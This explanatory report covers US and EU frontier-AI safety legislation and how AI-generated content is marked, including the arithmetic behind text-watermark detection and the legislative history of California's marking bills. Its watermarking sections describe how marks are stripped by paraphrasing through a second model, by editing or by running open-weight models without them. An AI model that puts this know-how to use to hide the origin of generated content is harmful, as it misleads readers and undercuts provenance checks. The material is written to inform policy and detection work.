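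Ball's point about safety plans is stronger. He read the amendments Anthropic had proposed that summer as making a developer's liability depend largely on how its plan compared with those of its peers. The final text made the comparison one of several considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive". A company could therefore follow the best plan in the industry and still lose in court. Ball feared this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, especially for companies that publish their models' weights. He also noted that the bill did not address what a developer should do if a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning made the model perform worse.

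The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, emphasised in *Guide to SB 1047* that under the new standard nobody would have to "prove" anything or fully prevent all harms. He and Ball were describing the same wording. Reasonable care is feasible because it depends on what people know how to do, so it gives little guidance when they know very little. Doctors and engineers work under this standard too, but courts can compare them with thousands of others in established professions, whereas in 2024 only a handful of companies were training frontier models.

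Ball's underlying objection was to regulation based on speculation. He conceded that if models became dangerous enough, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with foreseeable harm, but he did not think they were that dangerous yet.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not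 claim that developers would have been unable to comply.

### Published protocols in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for its contents. Developers had to explain "whether and how" they assessed and managed catastrophic risks.

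The July 2025 version shows how far Wiener had moved from SB 1047. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable.

SB 53, as Newsom signed it, requires a large developer to implement and comply with the framework it publishes (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The developer writes the promises itself, so it can always choose ones it is able to keep. If it doesn't know how to rule out a capability, it can describe the tests it runs and what it does when the results are unclear.

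The disadvantage is that a company with low standards can comply by publishing them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It preferred New York's RAISE Act, which at that point required reasonable safeguards and prohibited releasing models with unreasonable risks. Those requirements gave the public some recourse against a company that failed to protect it. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to turn the industry's best practices into binding standards.

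Publication may still put some pressure on developers. Customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and a developer that promises a test and skips it has broken the law. But the law works best against companies that make ambitious promises, so a cautious legal department has a reason to keep them vague.

### The RAISE Act before and after signature

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to write a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and implement appropriate safeguards before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited them from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, involving either a weapon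 of mass destruction or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this ban under strict liability. The label is debatable, because a court has to weigh a risk before calling it unreasonable. The act also counted harm inflicted by another person against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

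A developer could comply with the ban by not releasing a risky model, as the legislature evidently intended. But catastrophic risk has no standard measure and the act set no numerical limit on it, so developers of borderline models would have had to guess whether their models were too risky. The ban would have been much clearer in an extreme case. If a company's own tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company released it without safeguards, few judges would have needed an exact probability to find a violation.

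Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her approval memo, which says that she signed "on the basis of this agreement". The amending bill, S 8828, reached the Senate in January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

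The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeals the whole article that the 2025 act created and replaces it with a new one.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of risky models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers must publish how they review risks before deciding to deploy |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Developers must describe their own safeguards and comply with that description |
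| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the ban and a requirement for annual audits are gone. The new text follows SB 53 closely. Under this law, the state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident or breaking its own framework, but not simply for releasing a model that was too dangerous. The legislature kept the idea of "due care" only in its statement of intent.

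Removing the ban meant developers no longer had to guess about borderline models, but it also left the state without recourse in extreme cases. Legislators could have kept a narrower rule, such as one prohibiting release when a developer's own tests had found a listed capability and the developer had no working safeguard. Such a rule would not have required anyone to prove that a capability was absent.

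The amended law does give the state some information that the original would not have. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a rule about release does not cover that period.

### Chatbots for children and nudification apps

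The same problem arises with less catastrophic behaviour. AB 1064, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating and engaging in sexually explicit conversation.

Every general-purpose chatbot is foreseeably capable of these things at some rate. If a company reduced harmful replies to one in a million messages and children sent 100 million messages a day, the chatbot would still produce about 100 harmful replies daily, and the company could foresee this. Extra effort would lower the rate, but the chatbot would still be capable of harmful replies, which was the bill's test. A company that read the wording literally would have had to stop serving children. Newsom vetoed the bill in October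 2025 for roughly this reason, warning that it might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI.

On the same day he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to take particular measures. They must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. A company can take these measures and show that it has, although its chatbot may still give a child a harmful reply.

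The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has banned AI "nudification" systems in the EU since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Apps made to undress people in photographs are easy to identify by their purpose. General-purpose image generators are harder to classify, because many could produce the same pictures if a user found the right request. A ban on every system with that capability would have covered much of the industry. General-purpose generators are banned only if their providers have not put suitable safety measures in place to prevent such images.

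This test is more workable than AB 1064's. It is also technically easier to meet, since a company that runs an image generator can have software check each picture before the user sees it, whereas judging whether a chatbot is "encouraging" an eating disorder may require weeks of conversation. The test is harder for developers who publish an image model's weights to meet, because users can remove a separate filter. Those developers can leave explicit images out of the training data, but someone may restore the model's ability to generate them by fine-tuning it.

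### How developers and governments judge models in 2026

Frontier developers now make such judgments whenever they release a major model. They publish the results in a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what they found. A developer typically defines a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. It then gives the model relevant questions and tasks, asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, and decides from the evidence whether the model is above the threshold.

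When the evidence is unclear, a developer can treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic did this in May 2025, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out the relevant capability. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached a higher threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would detect a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

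These decisions resemble the first version of SB 1047 in that a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has to take extra precautions. But developers now decide after training the model, set the thresholds themselves, and don't swear to the answer under penalty of perjury. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 is based on tests and could turn out to be wrong.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting on a federal law that a group of US senators was discussing in September 2026. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary request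 proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

A developer can prove that it took reasonable steps with records of its tests, security measures and internal decisions. The power to block a release is harder to assess because the senators had not published a text. The government could point to a dangerous capability that testers had found if it had to show that a model was unsafe. But if the company had to show that its model was safe, it would face the same problem that lawmakers had spent six months trying to remove from SB 1047. The senators were still arguing about who would run the tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

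The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the protocols that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

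## How AI-generated content is marked and why marks fail

Several laws require AI companies to mark what their systems produce so that people or software can recognise it. A company can put a visible label on the content, attach a record of its origin to the file, or hide a pattern in the content itself. If the company does none of these, other people can run a classifier, which guesses from the content alone whether AI produced it. Each method works sometimes, but ordinary handling can defeat it. As of late 2026, the best marks in images and video survive most everyday edits, while marks in text often do not.

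### Labels and metadata

Visible labels are the simplest method. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snapchat puts a small ghost icon on images its AI generates and that Meta labels photorealistic ones. Viewers only have to recognise the label, which the company running the generator has to add. Cropping a picture can remove an icon in the corner, and copying a chatbot's answer leaves behind any notice displayed around it. OpenAI tells users they can request a visible label in an image prompt, so these labels mostly identify images from people who want to disclose that they used AI.

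Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about its origin and editing history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations launched in 2021. When a generator produces an image, it records which tool made the file, signs that record with a secret cryptographic key and ties the signature to the file's exact contents. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

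Signed metadata needs more cooperation than a label does. The developer has to sign the file, and every program and website that handles it afterwards has to keep the record, which many do not. OpenAI warns that metadata can disappear when someone uploads, downloads or resizes an image or converts it to another format. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and copied text has no file to carry one. But a signature is very hard to forge, and the record can contain much more detail than a hidden pattern can.

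### Watermarks in images, audio and video

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. PixelSeal, an image watermark from Meta, encodes a 256-bit message in pixel changes that people cannot see. A detector then tries to recover the message. On an unmarked image, it would get about half the bits (128) right by chance. It would get 148 or more right less than 1% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence of a watermark. Because an image has millions of pixels, the message can be spread widely enough that much of it survives when some pixels change.

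The developer has to add the watermark, but people who handle the content later do not have to preserve it. Detecting it requires knowing which scheme the developer used and usually having a secret key, so a detector for one company's watermark cannot be used to check for another company's.

### Classifiers

Classifiers need no cooperation from the developer. They learn to tell human and AI-generated content apart by training on large collections of both. In text, they can use habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of AI models overusing the word "quietly".

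OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in July 2023 because it was inaccurate. The best commercial classifiers have improved a lot since then, but their error rates depend on the texts tested. A person whose style happens to resemble a model's may be falsely accused far more often than average. Editing can remove the phrases a classifier relies on, and newer models may write differently, so developers have to keep retraining their classifiers. With a watermark, by contrast, a company can use probability to estimate how often the detector will flag somebody who has never used its model.

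### A text watermark worked through

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and software picks one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed hiding a pattern in these choices:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding text to produce a random number.
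2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share g of the words, and a "red" list.
3. It slightly raises the scores of the green words before picking the next word.
4. A detector with the key later reconstructs the lists and counts the green words.

The lists change from word to word, so a reader sees no pattern. A person writing without the key should land on green words about as often as chance predicts. If G of the T words in a text are green, the detector computes

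z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between the count of green words and the count expected by chance. In a text of 200 words, with half the vocabulary green at each step, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the text has 140 green words, z is about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000, so this text would be flagged as marked.

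If an editor rewrites the second half, the first 100 words still contain about 70 green ones, but only about 50 of the new words are green, by chance. The total falls to 120 and z to about 2.8, below the threshold.

The company could lower the threshold to catch such texts, but then the detector would flag more texts by people who never used the model. The figures below assume that the generator picks a green word 70% of the time, independently for each word.

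| Threshold | Unedited marked texts missed | Half-rewritten marked texts missed | False flags per 10 million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| z above 4 | 4% | 90% | about 300 |
| z above 3 | under 1% | 59% | about 12,000 |
| z above 2.33 | almost none | 30% | about 100,000 |

Suppose schools check 10 million essays, of which 100,000 are half-rewritten AI texts and the rest are honest work. At a threshold of 4, the detector catches about 10,000 of the AI texts and wrongly flags about 300 students. At 2.33, it catches 70,000 but wrongly flags about 97,000 students, so most of the accusations are false. The higher threshold may therefore be better for schools, even though it misses 90% of the AI texts.

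Even the figure of 300 may be too low. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score is an approximation and that detectors produce more false positives in practice than it predicts. A company can measure the false positive rate directly on human-written texts, but by the 3/n rule used earlier for dangerous failures, it would need about 100,000 of them without a single false positive to support a rate of 3 in 100,000.

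### How current text watermarks differ

Raising the scores of green words can make a model choose a slightly worse word. Companies now use schemes that avoid this on average. The model calculates its probabilities as usual, but the key and the preceding few words supply the randomness used to pick the next word. Somebody with the key can check later whether the words match it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2022, and in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* he traces Google's SynthID and the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models back to it.

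OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, is similar but leaves some of the choice to ordinary chance. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, gave Fan Xiaoli a simplified example (*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 2026). If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half the keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys, the chance still averages 50%. The remaining randomness keeps a model's answers varied but weakens the signal, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that the design makes detection harder.

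The worked example understates how much everyday editing weakens a watermark, because it replaces one continuous block of text and leaves the rest intact. When an editor changes scattered words, each change can also disrupt detection in the words that follow, because the watermark depends on the preceding words. If each choice depends on the previous four words, a word counts as intact only when it and those four are all unchanged. With 10% of words changed at random, about 59% remain intact (0.9⁵). With 25% changed, about 24% do. Detection fell similarly steeply in OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

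### Short and predictable text

For unedited text with 70% green words, the average z in the example is 0.4 × √T. It takes about 100 words to reach 4, and many emails, product reviews and social media posts are shorter. A 50-word message scores 2.8, the same as the half-rewritten 200-word text. The EU's code of practice on marking excludes texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University.

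A developer could strengthen the watermark by banning red words completely, and 16 tokens would then be enough to reach a z of 4. But sometimes only one word is right. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Banning that word would introduce an error, and allowing it would provide no evidence of the watermark. Mathematics and computer code contain many such words. AI proofreading is also hard to detect, because the person wrote nearly all the words and the model chose only the corrections.

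### Open-weight models and other companies' models

Software adds these watermarks while it runs a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses that software, so they can omit the watermark, just as they can omit a shutdown switch. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues) points out that earlier schemes rely on the model's parameters staying secret, and proposes a scheme designed for published models. But users can fine-tune an open model, which *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, identifies as an additional difficulty. Anyone who wants to mark text can do so easily, because SynthID-Text is included in a widely used free software library.

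Watermark detectors cannot identify AI-generated content from a company that ignores the rules and leaves it unmarked. Companies that cooperate each have their own key. Puccetti suggests a central service that would pass a text to every participating company's detector. This would be convenient, but false positives would add up. If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, about 18% of human texts would get at least one false flag. To keep that rate low, the companies would have to set much stricter thresholds and would miss more marked text.

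People also pass content from one model to another, which can remove a watermark. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) had one model write short texts with a SynthID watermark and a second model paraphrase them. The detector found the first watermark in 82% of the originals but in only 5 to 7% of the paraphrases. When the second model added its own watermark, a detector found the new watermark in about 40% of cases. When it added none, the paraphrases usually carried no detectable mark.

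### Why no watermark can be permanent

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. The first assumption is that an attacker can judge whether an altered version is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and could eventually lead to a broad range of other good responses. The attacker does not need the secret key or a model as capable as the original.

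The result holds because a detector with few false positives can flag only a small fraction of all possible good responses, so nearly all the versions that person can reach are unmarked. The second assumption is easier to doubt, because some requests have so few good answers that small changes cannot lead from one to another. But such text also leaves little room for a watermark.

A law requiring a mark that nobody could ever remove would therefore demand something impossible, at least where the proof's assumptions hold. The proof does not rule out a watermark that survives compression or takes a lot of effort to remove. So Nemecek and colleagues set aside unlimited attackers and ask whether marks survive what ordinary users do.

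### Measured robustness

In the main test, each detector was set to flag about 1% of unmarked content, then run on roughly 500 marked samples before and after an everyday edit.

| Content and watermark | Edit | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, PixelSeal | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% |
| Images, PixelSeal | Added noise | 100% | 100% |
| Video, VideoSeal | Faster playback | 100% | 100% |
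| Video, VideoSeal | Added noise | 100% | 97.8% |
| Audio, AudioSeal | Added noise | 100% | 93.4% |
| Audio, AudioSeal | Faster playback | 100% | 2.8% |
| Text, SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% |
| Text, SynthID-Text | Summary | 86.6% | 32.9% |

The result for summaries is worse than it looks because the detector also flagged 27.5% of summaries of unmarked text. A flag on a summary is therefore almost no evidence of where the text came from. The video result for faster playback is also less impressive than it looks, because the software sped up each clip by dropping frames and left the rest unchanged. Speeding up an audio recording, by contrast, changes the whole sound wave.

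Two developers could use the same watermark and report very different results if they set different detection thresholds. In an earlier test with only five recordings, AudioSeal's detector, at its published threshold, missed the mark in four of them after noise was added. With a lower threshold, which still flagged only about 1% of unmarked audio, the detector found the mark in 93.4% of noisy recordings.

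These figures are good evidence about a few common edits but weaker evidence about the products people use, because Nemecek and colleagues had to test freely available versions on smaller models. They also did not crop or rotate the images in this test.

OpenAI has published figures for a text watermark that it uses. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, at a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

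Making a watermark more robust also makes it easier to misuse, because someone can heavily edit a harmless marked text into a malicious one that still carries the developer's mark. Signed metadata would reveal the change, but it is easy to remove. Puccetti found that no single method for text met every requirement and recommended using watermarks and metadata together for general-purpose systems. Even then, a forger can remove the metadata and edit the marked text.

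### What companies had deployed by late 2026

Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies (Google, Meta and Amazon) that had deployed invisible watermarks of any kind, and only Google's covered text. OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier but had not released it because it was concerned about false positives, stigma for non-native speakers who use AI to help them write, and how easily people could remove the mark. In a survey, 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked their text.

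Anthropic now adds a version of SynthID-Text to Claude's output worldwide. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all its current models and many older ones, though six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI announced in October that it would begin marking eligible ChatGPT text and output from its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. The watermark is off by default for business customers who build on OpenAI's models, but they can turn it on anywhere.

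Since May 2026, OpenAI has marked images with both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark, and anyone can check an image or audio file on its website. OpenAI has also put an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its speech generator, and visible marks on video from Sora. Anthropic attaches C2PA metadata to supported files and offers a free checker. Meta uses AudioSeal for generated audio and has reported that it marks images and video, but has not published which schemes it uses.

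Detectors for text are much less accessible. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict theirs to approved organisations, partly because people could use an open detector to learn how to evade or forge the mark. In August, The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates, which a teacher or editor would need in order to decide how much weight to give a result.

Outsiders cannot easily check these watermarks without a key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries a watermark. None of the ten initial versions of the test found one. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to break rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. An unmarked model from another developer also produced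 a pattern of about the same size, so even a result that met his rules would not have settled whether Claude's text had a watermark.

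## Laws that require AI content to be marked and labelled

California, the European Union and India now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce, and each limits at least part of this duty to what is technically feasible. In May 2024, California's Assembly unanimously passed a much stricter bill, AB 3211, which would have required "maximally indelible" watermarks in everything an AI system generated. The bill failed in the Senate that August, and California enacted a less demanding one, SB 942, instead.

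### AB 3211 as the Assembly passed it

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 3211 in February 2024 to make deepfakes easier to recognise. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the plan was to label AI content as fake and camera recordings as real, and require large online platforms to show users those labels.

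Makers of AI generators would have had to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermarks into images, video, audio and text. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders would have had to let users mark their recordings. Platforms with at least a million Californian users would have had to label what people posted and use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find AI content that had lost its watermark or never had one.

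In April, the committee removed or narrowed some of the most troublesome clauses. One banned open-source systems whose watermarking function could be removed, which in practice meant all open-source systems. Another required detectors that could check "hundreds or thousands of pieces of content per minute". The committee's staff thought this would be far too expensive, so they required only a tool that could check one item at a time.

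The bill required a watermark to be "maximally indelible", which meant "as difficult to remove as possible" given the best current methods and the industry's standards. A company that used the best available watermark would have complied even if somebody later removed it. This requirement was demanding but feasible for images.

The definition was still badly designed. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, a guest article for Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, Ball pointed out that the best technique keeps changing. The bill did not specify how soon companies would have to switch to a new technique, or whether they could reject it because it harmed privacy or made the product worse.

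Text was harder to watermark. The committee's staff warned that there was no settled method and that short texts have little room for a mark. They gave the example of a watermark that consists of using the word "banana" ten times, which would be easy to miss in a long document but obvious in a 100-word one. The staff also thought that watermarks inevitably make the output worse, though newer schemes mostly avoid this.

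The clause on older models was the least feasible. A company could keep offering an older model without a watermark only if it published either a tool that recognised the model's output "with at least 99 percent accuracy" or research to "definitively demonstrate" that the model was incapable of producing content that people might mistake for authentic. Any good chatbot or image generator can produce such content, so no honest research could have shown otherwise.

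For unmarked text, no available tool could reliably do that. The figure was also poorly defined, because accuracy depends on which items the auditor tests. A tool that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate if 10 of 1,000 test items came from the model, but 50% accurate if 500 did.

The Assembly passed the bill 62–0 on 22 May 2024 (FastDemocracy, *California Digital Content Provenance Standards*, 2024). Mowshowitz, who considered the bill terrible, guessed that it passed unanimously because most members vote for nearly anything and rely on the governor to veto mistakes.

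### The June amendments and the objections

Wicks amended the bill in the Senate on 10 June. The California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) shows the old and new wording together. The amendments deleted the 99% test but also the exemption that depended on it, so companies would have had to watermark the output of older models too. Websites that hosted models for download would still have been barred from offering any model that did not add maximally indelible watermarks.

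A new clause required any system capable of producing "potentially deceptive content" to store a digital fingerprint of each such item in a searchable online database. A fingerprint is a short value calculated from the content, which lets software recognise an identical or similar item later. A company that runs its own image generator could do this, because it handles every image. Ball called the duty "flatly impossible" for developers of open-weight models. He was right about copies that other people run, because the developers do not see what users generate with them.

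The database would have worked badly for text even at a company that could build it. The bill defined potentially deceptive content as AI output that people could reasonably mistake for human work, which includes most of what a chatbot writes. Many short replies are also sentences that thousands of people have written, so a match would not show who wrote the text.

Industry groups had opposed the bill from the start. TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024) called its requirements "overly prescriptive" and technologically infeasible. In June a coalition that included TechNet told the Senate that the text watermarking requirement was "impossible to comply with" because "there isn't a program that can watermark text". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) reports this claim and notes that Google had announced a watermark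 for AI-generated text the month before. Text watermarks therefore existed, although they were fragile.

The coalition's objection to the platforms' duties was stronger. A platform could mark images from its own generator, but the coalition argued that platforms could not reliably detect content from another company's. Without that company's key or a common standard, a platform has to rely on a classifier, which can be wrong. But the bill required only "state-of-the-art" methods, so a platform could have complied by using the best classifier available, even if it mislabelled many posts.

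Wicks replied that no system was perfect, but that watermarks combined with testing and disclosure would make deception much harder. She still agreed to postpone the whole bill to 1 July 2026. Under the June text, the first duties would have begun in February 2025. The Senate committee explained that the delay would give the technology time to advance and legislators time to make changes in 2025.

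Both of the bill's best-known critics wrote after these amendments, but Mowshowitz quoted several clauses that legislators had already removed. He argued that "no one has any idea how to create a 99% accurate decoder" and concluded that the bill would ban essentially every useful generative model then in existence. This was a fair reading of the version the Assembly had passed. Part of his conclusion still applied to the amended bill, because websites would have had to withdraw nearly every model they hosted.

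Critics also disliked some provisions that were clumsy but easy to implement in software. A chatbot would have had to get the user's consent at the start of every conversation, and platforms would have had to add a spoken label to the beginning and end of audio clips, including clips recorded by people. Ball also noticed that the bill applied to a model that generates DNA sequences, where changing letters to embed a watermark could change the organism. This was probably an oversight that narrower definitions could fix.

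### The August version

By 23 August the California Legislature had rewritten most of the bill. It replaced "maximally indelible" with "difficult to remove or disassociate" and allowed companies to consider the quality of the content and widely accepted industry standards.

| Duty | Passed by the Assembly, May 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 23 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on AI content | "Imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark | Unchanged | Provenance data that is "difficult to remove or disassociate" |
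| Content covered | Images, video, audio and text | Unchanged | Images, video and audio |
| Older models without watermarks | Tool with "at least 99 percent accuracy", or proof that the model cannot deceive | Clause deleted | No separate rule |
| Database of fingerprints | None | Required for "potentially deceptive content" | Deleted |
| Platforms | Find unmarked AI content with "state-of-the-art techniques" | Unchanged | Label the provenance data they detect |
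| Reports of failures | Within 24 hours | Within 96 hours, if "material" | Test reports within 90 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | Unchanged | $100,000 per violation |

The new text covered only systems that could produce realistic depictions of people, places or events, which excluded the DNA models. Companies could use metadata, fingerprints or watermarks. It also dropped the consent requirement for chatbots. A website could host a downloadable model if the model let its provider add provenance data "to the greatest extent possible", even if a user could later switch the function off.

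These changes removed nearly all the requirements that companies could not meet. The bill still required platforms to label any item without readable provenance data as having "unknown provenance". Platforms could easily have complied, but almost every photograph taken before 2024 and most new ones would have received the label, so users would soon have learned to ignore it.

On 31 August, the last day of the session, the Senate moved AB 3211 to its inactive file at Senator Gonzalez's request, and the bill died.

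### SB 942 and what its detection tool covered

Senator Josh Becker's SB 942 required less. It applied to generators with more than a million monthly users, which had to include a hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", in images, video and audio. The mark had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Companies also had to offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for recognising their content. Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

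The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) explains that the bill avoided the word "watermark" so that companies could use whatever method worked, and that it left text out of the requirement to add hidden marks because marking text was "not yet feasible at scale".

Earlier versions of the bill also covered text. In January 2024, the California Legislature's *Consumer protection* (2024) stated an intent to let consumers find out whether "images, audio, video, or text" came from generative AI. That goal was broad enough to include every company's output, but it placed no duty on anyone. By May, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a detection tool for "text, image, video, audio, or multimedia content" created by a system "provided by the covered provider". No version with binding duties required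 a company to recognise content from anyone else's system.

In June the Assembly committee deleted "text" but left "other digital content". Its staff noticed that this could be read to include text. The final law refers only to image, video and audio content, or a combination of them.

Limiting the detection tool to a company's own output made it much more feasible. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had complained that detection tools were unreliable and that one had identified parts of the US Constitution as probably AI-generated. The committee's staff answered that a company knows which marks it adds and can look for them. It can also keep a record of everything it generates, perhaps as cryptographic hashes. But changing one pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so such a record would match only exact copies.

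SB 942 relied on contracts to cover models that other people run. A company had to require its licensees to keep the marking function, and had to revoke the licence of any licensee it knew had removed it. The staff acknowledged that licensees were still able to remove the function. Open-weight developers could feasibly meet this duty, but it did little about anonymous users who ignore their licences.

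### Delays and revisions in 2025 and 2026

SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Another bill by Wicks, AB 853, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed it to 2 August 2026, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes. AB 853, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, also revived parts of AB 3211 in a milder form. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data attached to content and must not knowingly strip it out, to the extent technically feasible. From the same date, websites that host models must not knowingly offer generators that don't mark their output. From 1 January 2028, new models of cameras and other recording devices must add provenance data by default, though users can turn it off.

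AB 2713, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, changes the platforms' duties before they take effect. AB 853 had let platforms comply by allowing users to download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners worried that this would encourage piracy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so under AB 2713 users will be able to download the data alone. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) also exempts platforms from acting on marks that do not work with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body".

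That second change makes the law feasible, because no platform can search for every company's private watermark. But it favours metadata that follows a public standard, such as C2PA's, and a screenshot removes that metadata. A watermark that survives a screenshot may not meet the test if its owner keeps the method secret. From January, a platform could therefore comply without labelling a marked AI image.

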